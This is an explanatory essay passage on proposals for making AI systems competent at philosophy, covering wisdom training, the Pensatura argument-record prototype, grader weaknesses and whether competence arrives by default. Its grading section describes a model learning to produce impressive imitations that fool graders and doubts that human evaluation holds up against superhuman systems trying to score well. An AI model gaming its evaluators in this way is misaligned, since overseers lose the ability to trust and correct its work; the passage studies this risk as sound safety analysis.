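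This also helps to answer the objection that wisdom is too vague to train. Psychologists disagree about what wisdom is. The preprint by Johnson and colleagues lists seven accounts, of which one includes regulating one's emotions and another includes balancing short-term and long-term interests. But the accounts overlap on qualities such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge and considering other people's perspectives. A grader doesn't need a definition of wisdom to see whether a model noticed that it lacked the patient's history.

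The reply works less well for the parts of wisdom outside this overlap. Most accounts of wisdom also include concern for other people, which self-monitoring does not guarantee. A good con artist knows the limits of his knowledge and can see things from his victim's point of view. Johnson and colleagues point out that people who are better at this kind of self-monitoring tend to care more about the common good. That may be because people grow up among others whose trust they need, and nobody knows whether the same pattern would hold for AI.

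### Keeping a record of arguments

The proposals so far try to improve a model's abilities. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, instead describes a way to improve what a model has to work with. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have built a prototype, Pensatura, which coordinates many AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections. The system keeps the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them.

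Each argument in the record has a list of premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Other arguments can attack the premises or that claim. Once someone has put an argument in a formal language, Pensatura can use the proof checker Lean to confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but Lean can't confirm the premises themselves. For example, the argument that the population in agony refutes average utilitarianism relies on the premise that adding people in slightly milder agony is not an improvement. An objection to that premise would go on the record. A later inquiry into whether to create huge numbers of AI systems with modestly good lives could then start from this argument and the objections to it.

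This proposal depends less on a general capacity than any of the others. A finished argument can apply to other problems even if the skill that produced it doesn't carry over, so the record could be useful if the bundle view is right. But models still have to judge every new argument and notice when an old one is relevant.

Clay and Ontiveros are starting with philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give a system that helped design its own tests. They hope to extend Pensatura to policymaking and medicine. If the bundle view is right, success with questions about AI research would be weak evidence that the system can handle those fields, so they should test it separately in each one. Testing will be difficult because nobody has agreed on what counts as success, and Clay is asking philosophers to help define it. The system is also expensive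 to run, since it already processes about two billion tokens, or pieces of text, every day.

Justin Weinberg, who introduced Clay's post on Daily Nous, is ambivalent about the project. He doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers, and he worries about what such systems might one day replace. He would still consider it an important technology if it came close to working.

### Graders who reward what looks good

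Most of these proposals depend on someone's ability to tell good philosophy from an imitation. Suppose 10 essays out of 1,000 are excellent, and a very good grader recognises all 10 but also wrongly passes 2% of the rest. The grader will pass about 30 essays, of which about 20 are not excellent. If developers reward a model for writing essays like those 30, and the imitations are easier to write, the model will learn to write imitations.

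Dai raised this problem in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He doubts that human evaluations are safe once a system with superhuman abilities is trying to score well on them. He also pointed out that, given how much philosophers disagree, many of their opinions and methods must be wrong, so even a grader who spots every imitation may reward mistakes.

Transfer would make the harm from bad grading worse. If half of what a model learns from three kinds of problem carries over to the other nine, its bad habits may carry over too. A model that has learned to impress ethicists with needless technicalities may also use them in epistemology, where nobody trained it and perhaps nobody is checking. On the bundle view, the harm would mostly be limited to the kinds of problem that were badly graded.

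One way to reduce the risk is to rate arguments instead of conclusions, as Cooper and colleagues do. Another is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Carlsmith hopes this will work, and that researchers will also get better at inspecting how a model reached its answer. Dai replied that scalable oversight has been underwhelming so far and seems to face special difficulties in philosophy.

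Another participant in the debate thought that researchers should work on the general problem of rewarding AI systems accurately, rather than on a separate solution for philosophy, because an economic policy can also look good and be bad. Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but that some philosophical mistakes might be permanent, such as using advanced technology to lock in their present values. Both could be right, since a general solution would help with philosophy too but might arrive too late to prevent such mistakes.

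### Whether competence will come by default

Developers may not need to do anything special to make AI good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people can do philosophy even though evolution selected for a broad ability to reason, not for right answers to Newcomb's problem. Similarly, any process that makes a system superintelligent might also make it good at philosophy.

This argument depends on a general capacity that extends well beyond philosophy, as in Williamson's account of everyday judgment. The strongest evidence for such a capacity in AI is that newer and larger models have generally been better at judging philosophical critiques. But Cooper and colleagues also suspected that training on mathematics and coding does not improve performance on conceptual questions. If more of AI's progress comes from that kind of training, its philosophical competence could fall behind its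 other abilities.

Bentham's Bulldog sees another reason for doubt. Reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, and someone who starts from the wrong moral intuitions can become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Some questions may also need more than reasoning. An AI that has never felt pain might not understand why pain is bad, although it could learn from human writing that people think so. Bentham's Bulldog finds both outcomes plausible. A participant in another online discussion, who was persuaded by much of Dai's writing, put the chance of competence by default at 30% or 40%, assuming developers succeed in making superintelligent systems try to do what people want.

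Carlsmith is more confident that the ability will come eventually, but he thinks the timing matters because developers may want to use AI systems to help make later systems safe, and the earlier systems would need good philosophical judgment to do this. Special training could be worthwhile even if it only brought the ability forward by a year or two. Developers could test whether such training is necessary by tracking scores on philosophical problems alongside scores in mathematics and coding, using kinds of problems they have kept out of training.

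Dai is afraid that by the time people notice a gap, AI systems will be better than humans at most other things and it will be too late to stop. He later thought of one narrow way out. The systems might realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is a reason to pause. He expects them to lack this self-knowledge by default too, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence.
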